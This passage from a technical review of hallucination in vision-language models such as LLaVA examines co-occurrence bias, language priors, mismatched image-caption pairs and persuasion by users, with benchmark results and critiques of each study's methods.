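|S(i) ∩ S(j)| / (|S(i)| + |S(j)|)

and add up the results. S(i) is the set of descriptions that mention object i, and the vertical bars mean the number of descriptions in a set. If 300 descriptions mentioned a washing machine, 100 mentioned an iron and 40 mentioned both, the pair would contribute 40 / 400 = 0.10. The most a pair can contribute is 0.5, when the two objects always appear together.

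Descriptions with hallucinations tended to have higher co-occurrence scores. But the formula as printed adds up pairs only for hallucinated objects, so a description without any would score zero however closely its real objects were associated. Longer descriptions with more objects would also tend to score higher. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that co-occurrence is associated with hallucination, and it can't show that co-occurrence caused the hallucinations.

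Zhou, Cui and colleagues also give a mathematical account of how the bias could arise. In their simplified model, the score for a second object is the evidence for that object plus the score already given to the first, and the model names the second object if the total is above zero. If grass scores 1.2 and the evidence for sky is −0.8, the total for sky is 0.4, so the model writes "sky" despite the evidence against it. They prove that, under their assumptions, training on data in which the pair appears together less often reduces errors about the second object. The proof assumes that the first object's score carries over to the second, and it doesn't establish that LLaVA works the same way.

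CAOS, short for Context-Aware Object Similarities, measures how close in meaning an invented object is to other objects. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, turned object names into vectors and compared them by cosine similarity, the measure that CC-SHAP also uses. For each invented object, they recorded its highest similarity to any object in three groups. The averages for the original LLaVA over 2,000 photographs were:

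- 0.38 for the objects really in the photograph
- 0.41 for those objects together with any named earlier in the description
- 0.50 for the three most common objects in MSCOCO

The objects LLaVA invented were thus closer to the most common training objects than to the contents of the photograph. An invented object that is itself one of the three most common training objects scores 1 in the last group, and a disproportionate share of the invented objects were of this kind. The second average can't be lower than the first, because the second group contains every object in the first group.

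Similarity in meaning is also different from co-occurrence, since a fork and a spoon are similar in meaning while a taxi and a traffic light mainly share a setting. More directly, 20% of the objects LLaVA invented were the ones that appeared most often in the training data with at least one object already named in the description. It is hard to say whether 20% is high without knowing how often real objects meet the same condition. CAOS also covers objects outside the MSCOCO list by having four vision-language models vote on whether each one is present. One of the four is a version of LLaVA, so the votes may reflect some of the bias under study.

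### An absent bench at the image tokens

These counts don't show whether the image or the model's own earlier words led it to invent an object. Tan and colleagues investigated this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. They had LLaVA describe MSCOCO photographs, recorded its vectors at every token from the image tokens through the end of the reply, and trained the probe to predict which objects the reply would mention.

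They then applied the probe to a conversation about a photograph of a skateboarder. The photograph had no benches, but LLaVA wrote that there were two. The probe gave "bench" a high probability at the word "benches", as expected, and also at some of the image tokens.

The image tokens come before all the text, and each position in LLaVA's language model can draw only on earlier positions, so nothing LLaVA wrote could have affected the vectors at the image tokens. In this example, the signal for a bench was therefore there before the reply began. Tan and colleagues suggest that the false belief may have originated when the model perceived the image. In their introductory example, by contrast, a model invents a fork after writing "knife".

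The probe can't show whether LLaVA misperceived something as a bench. Its training labels recorded what LLaVA mentioned, including its mistakes, not what was in the photographs. If LLaVA often mentions benches when describing skate parks, the probe could learn to predict "bench" from a ramp, which would be co-occurrence bias triggered by the image. The vectors also came from the layers of the language model, where learned associations may already have affected the image tokens. A single conversation shows that a false object can appear this early, but not how often it does.

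### Association or poor perception

If poor perception causes the errors, they should increase when objects are small, blurred or similar to something else. If association causes them, they should depend on which other objects are present. Khayatan and colleagues argue that LLaVA-1.5 sees well enough because it usually recognises objects that are present and rejects unrelated ones. But a model can reject a statue at a baseball game with little visual evidence, because statues seldom appear there. The same reliance on association makes it more likely to get the question about the cap wrong. Associated objects may also be harder to rule out by sight, since a batter's helmet looks something like a cap, while nothing at a baseball game is likely to look like a statue.

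Low attention to the image may not be a reliable sign that a model has ignored it and invented an object. *HaloProbe* (2026) found that average attention to the image differed between real and invented objects, but the difference largely disappeared after separating first mentions from repeated ones. Invented objects were more often first mentions, which had distorted the average.

Edited photographs give stronger evidence of co-occurrence bias. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) took pairs of objects that often appear together, erased one and asked about it. In one example, they removed a skateboard's wheels and asked what the wheels were made of, with "there are no wheels" as an option. LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) answered 29.3% of such questions correctly, and 43.8% when it reasoned step by step. A LLaVA-OneVision model scored 42.1% without step-by-step reasoning and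 43.4% with it. The best score by any model was 64.5%.

These scores don't measure co-occurrence bias alone. Some questions offered an absurd choice, such as wheels or chicken wings, when the right answer was neither, and accuracy on those questions was only 31.6% across all the models. The erasure also leaves the accompanying object in the photograph. To find out whether the skateboard leads a model to report wheels, a researcher would have to remove the skateboard as well and see whether the model still reports them.

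Zhou, Jia and colleagues also had a language model sort the written reasoning behind the wrong answers into three types of association. It attributed 34.8% of the errors to the scene, 33.2% to an activity that suggested a missing participant and 26.9% to a whole object that suggested a missing part. The other 5.1% were unclassifiable or had another cause. The scheme had no category for misreading the image, so the results cannot show whether that explains the errors better than association does. The researchers also inferred the causes from the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the vision-language model reached its answers.

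*Causal-HalBench* (2025) comes closer to a causal test. It uses an image generator to replace an object in a photograph with one that seldom appears in such a scene, then pairs the altered photograph with the original. Comparing a model's answers across each pair measures how much they depend on the usual combination of objects. An ideal test would change only the object that usually accompanies the hallucinated one, without altering the area where the hallucinated object would be. If adding an iron to a scene made a model more likely to report an absent washing machine, poor visual perception would be an unlikely explanation.

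*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) tested a model on photographs containing a dining table but no people, cups or bottles, and the model often reported those objects anyway. Removing the parts of its internal vectors most closely tied to text substantially reduced these errors. This fits the idea that learned text associations contribute to the errors, but they would also fall if the change simply made the model name fewer objects.

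In an example from *HIME* (Akl, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of a bed and added a chair and a couch that were not there. An existing method that edits every chosen layer equally removed the chair from the description, but also removed the bed. HIME, which varies the strength of the edit from layer to layer, removed both the chair and the couch and kept the bed.

Tan and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a list of likely objects from a separate object detector and adjusted the model's token probabilities to favour words that the list made more likely. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 29.6% to 5.3%. Most of this gain depended on the list, since the same procedure without it reduced the share only to 18.1%. Better information about objects would help with both association and poor perception, so the improvement doesn't show which caused the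 errors. Accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose by only one percentage point, although the adjustment was much weaker there.

### When an association is a fair inference

Associations are often correct, and people rely on them too. Neuhaus and Hein found evidence of this in POPE's labelling errors. Among objects that MSCOCO recorded as absent, 0.3% of the random ones were visible, compared with 2.2% of those that usually appear in such scenes and 2.6% of those that are generally common. General frequency is therefore just as useful a guide as co-occurrence. The original annotators had missed chairs behind a tennis player and people behind glass, for example. A model that correctly answered "yes" when asked about these objects would have been marked wrong.

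Tan and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA wrote that a person was cutting a pizza with a knife and fork, and they count both utensils as hallucinated. But cutting a pizza normally requires some kind of blade, so it is fair to infer that the person is probably using a knife or a pizza cutter, even if the photograph doesn't show one. There is no similar reason to infer a fork, and a rationale shouldn't present either utensil as visible.

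To be useful, an association also has to come from similar cases. Texts about ironing at home are a poor basis for predicting what is on the back of a taxi, and even a good association should be overridden when the photograph clearly contradicts it. The same applies to the model's learned general knowledge, such as that people usually iron indoors, which can cause errors even when no particular object or word triggers it.

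### Swapping a keyword in the caption

Testing whether a keyword suggests a story requires changing only that word and comparing the rationales. Such tests on LLaVA-style models are hard to find. The closest work is *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), which pairs memes with small changes that would reverse their labels, and gives a reason for each. One meme about how slaves were mistreated is labeled "not harmful" because "mistreated" condemns what happened. Changing that word to "disciplined" would make the meme harmful. In another, someone rips up a study guide after failing a test, and changing "study guide" to "Quran" would turn frustration into religious hostility.

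These changes alter the meaning, so a good model should change both its label and its rationale. They can reveal a model that reacts to "slaves" and overlooks "mistreated". But a changed rationale wouldn't by itself be a sign of bias. The reasons supplied with the memes also don't show how LLaVA explains them.

A third meme has a question about whether someone wants to talk about "molly" over an ordinary reaction picture. It is labeled "harmful" because "molly" can mean a drug, and changing the word to "music" would reverse the label. The drug reference is a reasonable reading, but a rationale saying that the person sells drugs would make a claim that neither the word nor the picture supports.

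A test for co-occurrence bias would also need word swaps that preserve the caption's meaning. A researcher could show the ironing photograph with the caption "Man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi", then replace "ironing" with "pressing". Both captions are true, which avoids the separate problem of captions that contradict the picture. The researcher could collect many rationales for each caption and count how often they mention a washing machine. If "ironing" produced more mentions, the word itself would be responsible. Equal counts would be harder to interpret, because the photograph also shows the ironing and could suggest a washing machine under either caption.

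## When text learned in pre-training outweighs the image

A language prior is broader than co-occurrence bias because it can be a general belief about the world, such as that bananas are yellow or that parents look after children. Suppose a picture shows a rabbit chasing a tiger, and a model has to choose between "a rabbit is chasing a tiger" and "a tiger is chasing a rabbit". Both sentences contain the same words, so which words often appear together doesn't help the model choose. A model that picks the second sentence is probably relying on what it has learned about tigers and rabbits.

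Text learned in pre-training can outweigh the image even without a misleading caption, so this problem differs from false text supplied by a user. The resulting rationales are also hard to catch because they match what most readers expect, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit.

### Telling a language error from a visual error

A model that calls the tiger the hunter might have misread the picture, or it might have relied on text it learned in pre-training. In *HallusionBench*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate these causes by editing images and asking the same question again. They called a false assumption drawn from what the model had learned a "language hallucination", and a misreading of the image a "visual illusion". Their benchmark has 1,129 yes-or-no questions and 346 images, including 181 that experts altered by hand.

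In one example, GPT-4V correctly answered without a map that Delaware was the farthest north of the states in question. It gave the same answer when the researchers supplied a map on which they had swapped Delaware and Arizona. They counted this failure to respond to the changed evidence as language hallucination. If a question required an image and the model answered wrongly even with the unaltered one, they counted the error as a visual illusion.

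By this method, 26% of the failures of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 were language hallucinations and 51% were visual illusions, with the rest mixed or uncertain. The figures for GPT-4V were 22% and 46%. But a model may also repeat its answer because it missed the edit, which would be a visual error, or because it tends to give the same answer to everything. LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" 27 percentage points more often than it should have, and its overall accuracy of 47% was about the same as random guessing. The split is therefore a rough guide at best, but editing the image and repeating the question is still a useful way to look for a language prior.

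### Pictures that reverse who does what

In *Seeing vs. Believing*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language priors with 400 generated pictures of role reversals, such as a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. They used verbs for which swapping the two participants changes the meaning, such as "chase" but not "play with". For each verb, a language model wrote an ordinary sentence and a reversed version, and an image generator drew the reversed one. People then removed unclear pictures. The models under test chose which of the two sentences better described each picture.

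Five people averaged 94.8% and took under four seconds per question. Four proprietary models scored between 80.5% and 89.3%. In the main results, Ling and colleagues asked eight smaller instruction-tuned models for just a letter, and seven of them scored between 32.8% and 42.0%. Random guessing on 400 two-option questions would nearly always score between 45% and 55%, so these seven scores are below chance, although Ling and colleagues describe them as chance level. Below-chance scores are better evidence of a language prior than chance-level scores would be, because they mean the models systematically chose the ordinary sentence.

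The eighth model, LLaVA-NeXT, scored 47.5%, which is consistent with guessing. Its F1 score, which falls when a model favours one option regardless of the question, was only 0.35. A model that always chose the same letter would get roughly these scores. The test shows that LLaVA-NeXT failed to recognise the reversals, but gives little evidence about whether a language prior was the reason.

Ling and colleagues also had each model describe the picture, then gave the description and the question to three stronger models. The stronger models chose the right sentence 76.2% of the time using Qwen3-VL-Instruct's descriptions, although Qwen3-VL-Instruct itself had chosen correctly for only 38.0% of the pictures. Its descriptions often contained information that its answers did not reflect. The stronger models chose correctly only 54.8% of the time using LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions, so the reversal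 was usually missing or unclear in those descriptions too. They chose correctly about 98% of the time when given the text used to generate the pictures, which shows that the questions themselves were not the main difficulty.

A visual explanation remains possible for some models. To check the pictures, Ling and colleagues used a version of CLIP to score how well each matched the correct sentence and the reversed one. The average scores were practically identical, at 0.295 for both, which they took as a sign that recognising the objects isn't enough to solve the task. But LLaVA-NeXT also has a CLIP image encoder, and if that encoder conveys little about who is acting on whom, the language model has to rely mostly on its expectations. The identical scores may equally come from CLIP's text encoder, so they don't show whether the image encoder is at fault.

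### Does reasoning help?

Ling and colleagues tested six reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These models scored between 54.5% and 68.3%, better than the instruction-tuned models but well below people. The researchers also asked the instruction-tuned models to reason first, and then tried a structured prompt that told every model to describe the picture, analyse both options and consider that the scene might be uncommon.

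| Model | Letter only | With reasoning | With structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 47.5% | 45.8% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 36.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct (8B) | 38.0% | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking (8B) | – | 64.0% | 70.3% |

Reasoning helped Qwen3-VL-Instruct a great deal and LLaVA-NeXT not at all. This fits the results for their descriptions, since reasoning can only lead a model to the right answer if the model has detected the reversal. Reasoning also increased Qwen3-VL-Instruct's response time from 0.9 seconds, when it answered with only a letter, to 7.7 seconds. Qwen3-VL-Thinking took 10.6 seconds.

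Fine-tuning offers a faster remedy. Ling and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on 60% of the pictures and tested it on the rest, which raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 42.5% to 57.5%. However, the unusual sentence is correct for every picture in the set, so the model could have learned to choose whichever sentence sounds stranger without looking more closely at the picture. The structured prompt's reminder about uncommon scenes could have a similar effect. A fair test would include ordinary pictures too, to check whether the model still gets those right.

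### Four ways the reasoning goes wrong

Ling and colleagues sorted 200 errors made under the structured prompt into four types. In one type, which they call statistical frequency bias, the model's rationale includes the relevant evidence, but its answer follows what usually happens. For example, a rationale from InternVL-3.5, a reasoning model, described a boy holding a woman's hand as slightly ahead of her. It then added that a parent typically leads a child, and the model chose "a parent is guiding a little boy". Being slightly ahead is weak evidence that the boy was leading, so this picture may be less clear than the researchers intended. But the rationale does show the general assumption behind the answer.

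In a logical impossibility error, the model rejects a scene because it could not happen. Given a choice between a cat swatting a toy mouse and a toy mouse swatting the cat, Gemma 3 labeled the second option "physically impossible" and selected the first. This reasoning is sound for the real world but does not establish what the picture shows.

Semantic binding failure occurs when a model recognises the participants in an image but mixes up their roles. Given a picture of a dragon stabbing a knight, Gemma 3 mentioned the dragon's sword but wrote that the knight was attacking. The rationale sounds plausible, but it is hallucinated because the picture contradicts it.

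The last type, alignment failure, is a correct chain of thought followed by the wrong label. One picture shows a man on a bicycle and a girl walking beside him, holding a rope tied to the handlebars. InternVL-3.5 described all this, ruled out option A because the girl wasn't on the bike, and concluded that the answer had to be B. It then gave A as its final answer. The rationale was grounded in the image but can't explain the answer, because it supports the other option. The mistake appears only in the label, so someone who didn't read the reasoning would think that the model had misread the picture.

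Ling and colleagues attribute this reversal to the language prior returning at the last step, but the model may simply have confused the two letters. Repeating the question with the options swapped would help distinguish these explanations, since a language prior should favour the ordinary sentence in either position. Reasoning changes the kinds of errors as well as their number. Frequency bias and binding failures were most common in the instruction-tuned models, whereas impossibility and alignment errors became more common in the models that reason.

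### Evidence from inside the models

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten vision-language models for the conflict between the image and text learned in pre-training. They used 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and compared the scores for the pictured colour and the usual one at every layer. By their count, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 gave the pictured colour for 460 of them and the usual colour for 33, so a language prior about colour misled it only occasionally.

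Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether the errors came from poor perception. If they did, the model's internal vectors should contain less information about the colour when it answers wrongly. They measured the distance between the vectors for a blue banana and those for a yellow one. In most of the models, this distance was about the same for right and wrong answers. A simple classifier could also read the colour from early layers almost equally well in both cases. The team concludes that the models encode the colour but fail to use it when answering.

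The result is less clear for LLaVA-1.5 itself. In the smaller version, the distance was 20% greater when the answer followed the picture, so weaker visual information may have contributed to its errors. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the opposite pattern.

While a model processed the blue banana, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then replaced its vectors at one layer with those from a yellow banana. This switched 78 of 100 answers by the smaller LLaVA-1.5 from the unusual colour to the usual one. Replacing only the vectors at the image tokens switched 77, and replacing only those at the text tokens switched one. The answers therefore depended on colour information at the image tokens. However, the replacement gives the model information from a yellow banana, so it can't explain why a model sometimes answers "yellow" when it has information from a blue one. Adjusting the vectors to favour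 the image, a more direct remedy, improved results by at most 3.8% and made them worse in some set-ups.

### Testing the prior by rewording the caption

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, study the same conflict by asking models to fill a gap in a caption, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The picture for this example shows the women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball. A model that answers "volleyball" from the caption alone, and keeps that answer after receiving the picture, shows what they call language bias.

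They measure the strength of the prior from the text alone:

prior = P(model's guess) / (P(model's guess) + P(correct word))

If the caption gave "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.02, the prior would be 0.60 / 0.62 = 0.97. A second measure, coverage, is the share of visual details relevant to the missing word that the caption mentions. A caption that mentions four of five such details has a coverage of 0.8. All five models tested, including two versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, made more errors when the prior was stronger, and four of them made fewer errors when coverage was greater.

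To find out where the errors arise, Fang and colleagues asked three kinds of question before looking at the final answer: whether soccer was being played, whether the women were playing soccer, and whether the women were playing volleyball. In the biased cases, the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 scored 83.8% on both of the first two kinds but 29.7% on the third. It scored 61.1% on the third kind in cases where seeing the picture had corrected its first guess. The model often recognised what was there but failed to reject the likely alternative.

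The right answer is always "yes" for the first two kinds of question and always "no" for the third, so a tendency to answer "yes" would produce some of this pattern. That tendency would not so easily explain why the third score was twice as high in the corrected cases.

Some models answered all three kinds correctly and still filled the gap with the wrong word. Fang and colleagues found that this happened slightly more often when the prior was 0.99 or above. The largest difference was in the 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, whose accuracy fell from 97.7% (1 error in 43 cases) to 89.9% (10 errors in 99). With so few errors, the evidence is weak for any one model, although accuracy fell in all five.

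The main intervention was to reword captions to weaken the prior while keeping the meaning, with 100 such pairs for each model. One caption described a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman was "holding up to her __". Changing this to "holding in front of her __" cut the prior for "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to the correct "face". But the reworded text alone favoured "face", so the new answer doesn't show that the model was relying more on the image.

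In a better example, the image shows a man in a pool of water holding up a child. Rewording the caption lowered the prior for "tube" only from 0.95 to 0.87, so "tube" was still the likelier answer from the text alone, but the model's answer changed to "child". The weaker prior probably allowed the image to change the answer. Fang and colleagues selected the pairs to show that such cases exist, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how common they are. They also acknowledge that rewording changes more than the prior, so the prior may not be the only cause.

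### Why longer answers drift from the image

Invented objects tend to appear late in a long answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PerturboLLaVA* that this happens because each new sentence gives the language model more text to continue from, until it relies mostly on language patterns and little on the picture. A rationale for the ironing photograph might begin with the man and the taxi, then move on to how people usually iron and why he must be in a hurry.

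In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that models hallucinate more in long answers because those answers must be coherent and complete, not because of length itself. A coherent answer fits what came before without repeating it, and a complete one covers the scene fully. Once a model has mentioned everything it can recognise, it can meet both demands only by adding things that it can't see clearly or that aren't there.

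Two experiments gave models less to describe. In one, photographs were cropped to roughly the middle third. In the other, the prompt included two true sentences about the photograph and a request for other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in the answer in both cases. Accumulated text is a hard way to explain the cropping result, because the model had not written any more than it had for the full photograph.

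The added sentences are weaker evidence because they also put more text before the answer. The appendix to *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* describes a follow-up that partly addresses this. Every prompt had four sentences, but some prompts replaced filler with descriptions of the photograph. More description still led to earlier errors. The accumulated-text account could still be right if text about the scene draws the model away from the picture more than filler does.

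Zheng and colleagues also used five different prompts to ask for a description of each photograph. On average, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one of the five answers. The errors were therefore too consistent to be random slips that build up as the answer gets longer. Both accounts are consistent with this result, because the same scene may produce the same expectations each time. Both could also be true, since a model could run out of things to describe and then fill the rest of its answer from its language prior.

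### A training remedy and a decoding remedy

To counter this, Chen and colleagues train the model with misleading text. For example, they add a passage about motorcycles being designed for human riders to a question about who is sitting on a motorcycle. The picture shows a dog on it, so the correct answer is still "a dog". They used GPT-4o to write such passages for about 160,000 of LLaVA-1.5's training samples.

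They explain the idea by treating the probability of a word as a product:

p(word) ∝ image term × language term

Suppose the image term is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "man", while the misleading passage makes the language term 0.1 for "dog" and 0.9 for "man". The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the model gives "man" a probability of 69%. The correct answer, "dog", becomes more likely than "man" only if its image term is more than nine times as high. Chen and colleagues assume that the language term stays fixed, which would mean that training can only strengthen the image term. But their training also updates the language model, which could instead learn to ignore the passage before the question.

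Zheng and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust how it chooses words. Their method, HalTrapper, first collects objects that the model is likely to invent. It adds "There is also" to a finished description to see what the model comes up with, and checks which earlier objects have a similar pattern of attention to the image. It also asks the model eight times to imagine what lies outside the frame. The model then writes a new description, with two scores for each possible next word:

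new score = 2 × normal score − score with the suspect objects listed

Listing "book" as a suspect might raise its score from 3.0 to 4.5. Subtracting that increase from the original score gives a new score of 1.5. If "table" scored 2.8 without the list and 2.7 with it, its new score would be 2.9, and the model would write "table". For a photograph of a museum clock, HalTrapper removed a chair and a bottle that LLaVA-1.5 had added.

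Both teams tested detailed descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, though not on the same photographs:

| | Chen and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object | 54.2% → 36.1% | 55.6% → 45.2% |
| Share of named objects that were invented | 15.0% → 10.4% | 15.8% → 12.1% |
| Average length | 100 → 89 | 104 → 102 |

Misleading text reduced errors more, but some of the gain may come from shorter descriptions, which leave less room for invention. Chen and colleagues' standard version warned the model to ignore the passage. Removing the warning further reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object, to 32.3%, but also shortened the descriptions to 78 and lowered scores on general tests. Inserting unrelated text barely helped, at 52.4%, so the passages had to match the scene to have much effect.

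The training took 6.4% more time and 2.6% more memory, not counting the work of having GPT-4o write the passages. Afterwards the model runs at its usual speed. HalTrapper needs no training but adds work to every answer: the extra continuation, the eight imagined scenes and a second score for each word. Zheng and colleagues don't report how long this takes. When they had GPT-4o give descriptions of 50 photographs an accuracy score out of 10, the average rose only from 6.06 to 6.12. Their main measure counts invented objects, whereas GPT-4o also considered errors such as wrong colours and numbers.

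Neither team tested whether its method improves rationales. Counting invented objects would not detect an invented story, such as the claim that the man ironing on the taxi is late for work.

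## Rationales for images and captions that do not match

An image and a caption that don't match form an incongruous pair. This creates a different problem from a language prior, because the rationale must account for two supplied sources that conflict. Suppose the ironing photograph came with the caption "Man ironing clothes on the back of a fire engine". A grounded rationale would describe the vehicle in the photograph as a taxi, despite the caption.

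### Kinds of mismatch

In a contradiction, the image and the text can't both be right. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, distinguish conflicts over objects, attributes and relationships. An attribute conflict gives an object the wrong property, such as calling a green apple red. A relationship conflict puts the right objects in the wrong arrangement, such as a cat on the table when it is on the floor. They define an object conflict as

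objects in the text ⊄ objects in the image

meaning that the text mentions at least one object that the image doesn't contain. This works for questions about a picture but is too strict for captions, which can truthfully mention things outside the frame. A caption saying that the man's brother was driving the taxi wouldn't contradict the ironing photograph just because the brother isn't visible.

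Irrelevant text is unrelated to both the picture and the question. *When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026) uses the narrower category of off-question text, which describes the picture correctly but doesn't help answer the question. It also distinguishes text that merely contradicts the picture from "option-redirecting" text, which is written to support a particular wrong answer. For the question "What is the man ironing on?", "The taxi is yellow" would be off-question, and "The board is fixed to the back of a bus" would be option-redirecting if "bus" were one of the choices.

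When a caption is deliberately ironic, the writer wants the reader to notice that it does not match the image. For example, one meme puts a sentence about the beauty of the Earth over a picture of a tray of chicken nuggets. A rationale that only corrected the sentence would be grounded in the image but would miss the joke. A good rationale has to identify the mismatch and explain its purpose. Research on mismatched pairs mostly treats a mismatch as an error, so a model trained on its data could learn to correct ironic captions as if they were mistakes.

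The last kind is a genuine photograph with a false claim. If a newspaper ran the ironing photograph under a headline about a laundry workers' strike, nothing in the image would contradict it. Showing that the headline was false would usually require finding out where the photograph came from.

A model given the fire-engine caption can respond in four ways. It can follow the text and describe a fire engine, follow the image and describe a taxi, blend the two into a yellow fire engine with a taxi sign, or invent a link, for example that the fire service has borrowed a taxi. The invented link is the hardest for a reader to catch because it makes the image and caption seem consistent.

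### Correct, false and irrelevant text

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models follow the image or the text. It paired each of 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages with three kinds of text. Matched text is enough to answer the question correctly without the image, while corrupted text is enough to answer it but leads to a wrong answer. Irrelevant text came from random Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o wrote the matched and corrupted text for most of the questions, and every prompt warned the model being tested that the text might contain errors.

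The main measure covers only questions for which a model gives one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone:

text preference = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

Here are results for everyday questions about photographs, with corrupted text:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
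| LLaVA-NeXT (13B) | 81.0% | 37.6% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

The smallest LLaVA-NeXT model followed the text almost as often when the text was wrong (85.5%) as when it was right (86.3%), so it was hardly using the image to check the text. Irrelevant text left its accuracy unchanged at 79.4%. The danger therefore comes from text that seems to answer the question, as a false caption usually does.

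Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o had similar text preferences, but Qwen2-VL lost 35 percentage points of accuracy and GPT-4o lost only 8. Text preference is the share of text answers among those that match either the image or the text, so it leaves out answers that match neither. If a model gave 50 image answers, 20 text answers and 30 others, its text preference would be 20 / 70, or 29%, although half of its answers did not match the image. The other answers may include blends of the image and the text, but also image or text answers in different words, because Deng and colleagues required an exact match.

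In the same study, models also tended to follow whichever source, image or text, gave the more confident answer on its own. When neither gave a confident answer, the models often produced an answer that matched neither. Placing the text before the image increased the preference for text in Phi3.5, the only model tested this way. The original LLaVA design puts the image first, so it avoids that disadvantage.

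Their theoretical explanation is that models train on far more text than image–text data. With N text samples and M image–text samples, their limit on the expected error for image–text tasks includes the term

N / (N + M) × cross-modal error

and the limit for text-only tasks has M in place of N on top. With 99 text samples for every image–text sample, the multipliers are 0.99 and 0.01. But these are upper limits, and a higher limit on a model's errors with images doesn't prove that it will side with the text when the two disagree.

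Telling the smallest LLaVA-NeXT to focus on the image raised its accuracy with corrupted text only from 28.7% to 34.3%. Training the model on 1,000 examples, including questions with each of the three kinds of text, raised that accuracy to 71.3%. Accuracy fell slightly in the other conditions, from 92.3% to 87.6% with matched text and from 79.5% to 77.5% with no added text. The training helped much less with mathematical figures, where average accuracy across the three kinds of text rose from 41.0% to 41.6%.

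### Questions that conflict with the picture

In the MMMC dataset (Multimodal Modality Conflict), the question itself contradicts the picture. For example, a model asked for the colour of the ball in a photograph of a surfing dog should reply that there is no ball. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues started with ordinary questions about photographs and had GPT-4o-mini replace an object, attribute or relationship with one that conflicted with the picture. People then checked the results, leaving 18,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing.

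Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared three remedies. The first was a prompt asking the model to check whether the image contained what the question mentioned. The second was supervised training on 10,000 questions with correct answers. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received +1 if the finished answer meant the same as the reference and −1 if it didn't. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it accepted something in the question that the picture didn't show. These are the shares of hallucinated answers, as judged by a GPT-4o model:

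| Model | Unchanged | Prompt | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 83.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |

A second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the unchanged LLaVA-1.5 a rate of 93.3%, so the exact rates depend on the judge. The GPT-4o figures are the fairer test of reinforcement learning, because Llama-3.3-70B also assigned the rewards during training. Both judges ranked reinforcement learning first for all four models.

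The prompt's effect depended on the model, and the smallest model became considerably worse. Reinforcement learning was the least stable remedy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues limited it to 1,000 training examples because longer runs made models collapse. Even with that limit, InstructBLIP, an older model of a different design, began to write long, repetitive replies. Supervised training gave the LLaVA models smaller gains, but its results varied less from run to run.

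Every MMMC question conflicts with its picture, so a model that learned to deny whatever the question mentioned would score well. Results on general benchmarks are some evidence that the models didn't learn this. After either kind of training, LLaVA-1.5 did about as well as before on nine of these benchmarks, and LLaVA-NeXT improved on HallusionBench. Relationship conflicts remained the hardest and object conflicts the easiest. The difficulty with relationships matters because rationales often depend on who is doing what to whom.

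### When a user argues for the wrong answer

Unlike a caption, which states a false claim once, a user may argue for it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* with ConText-VQA, a set of 920 multiple-choice questions that all 11 of their models had first answered correctly. They then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong option. One type of message only repeated the claim, and the others appealed to logic, expertise or emotion.

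In one example, the highest bird in a photograph is flying. The logical message, which the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to write, cites folded wings and a lack of motion blur as evidence that the bird is perched. This message is a hallucinated rationale, so the experiment also tests whether a model will accept an invented reason from another source.

After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision kept 75.0% of its correct answers when the message only repeated the claim, but 43.4% when it gave logical reasons. GPT-4o did the opposite, keeping 26.4% under repetition and 79.6% under logical argument. Zhang, Ding and colleagues suggest that proprietary models may yield to repetition because their developers have trained them heavily to follow instructions.

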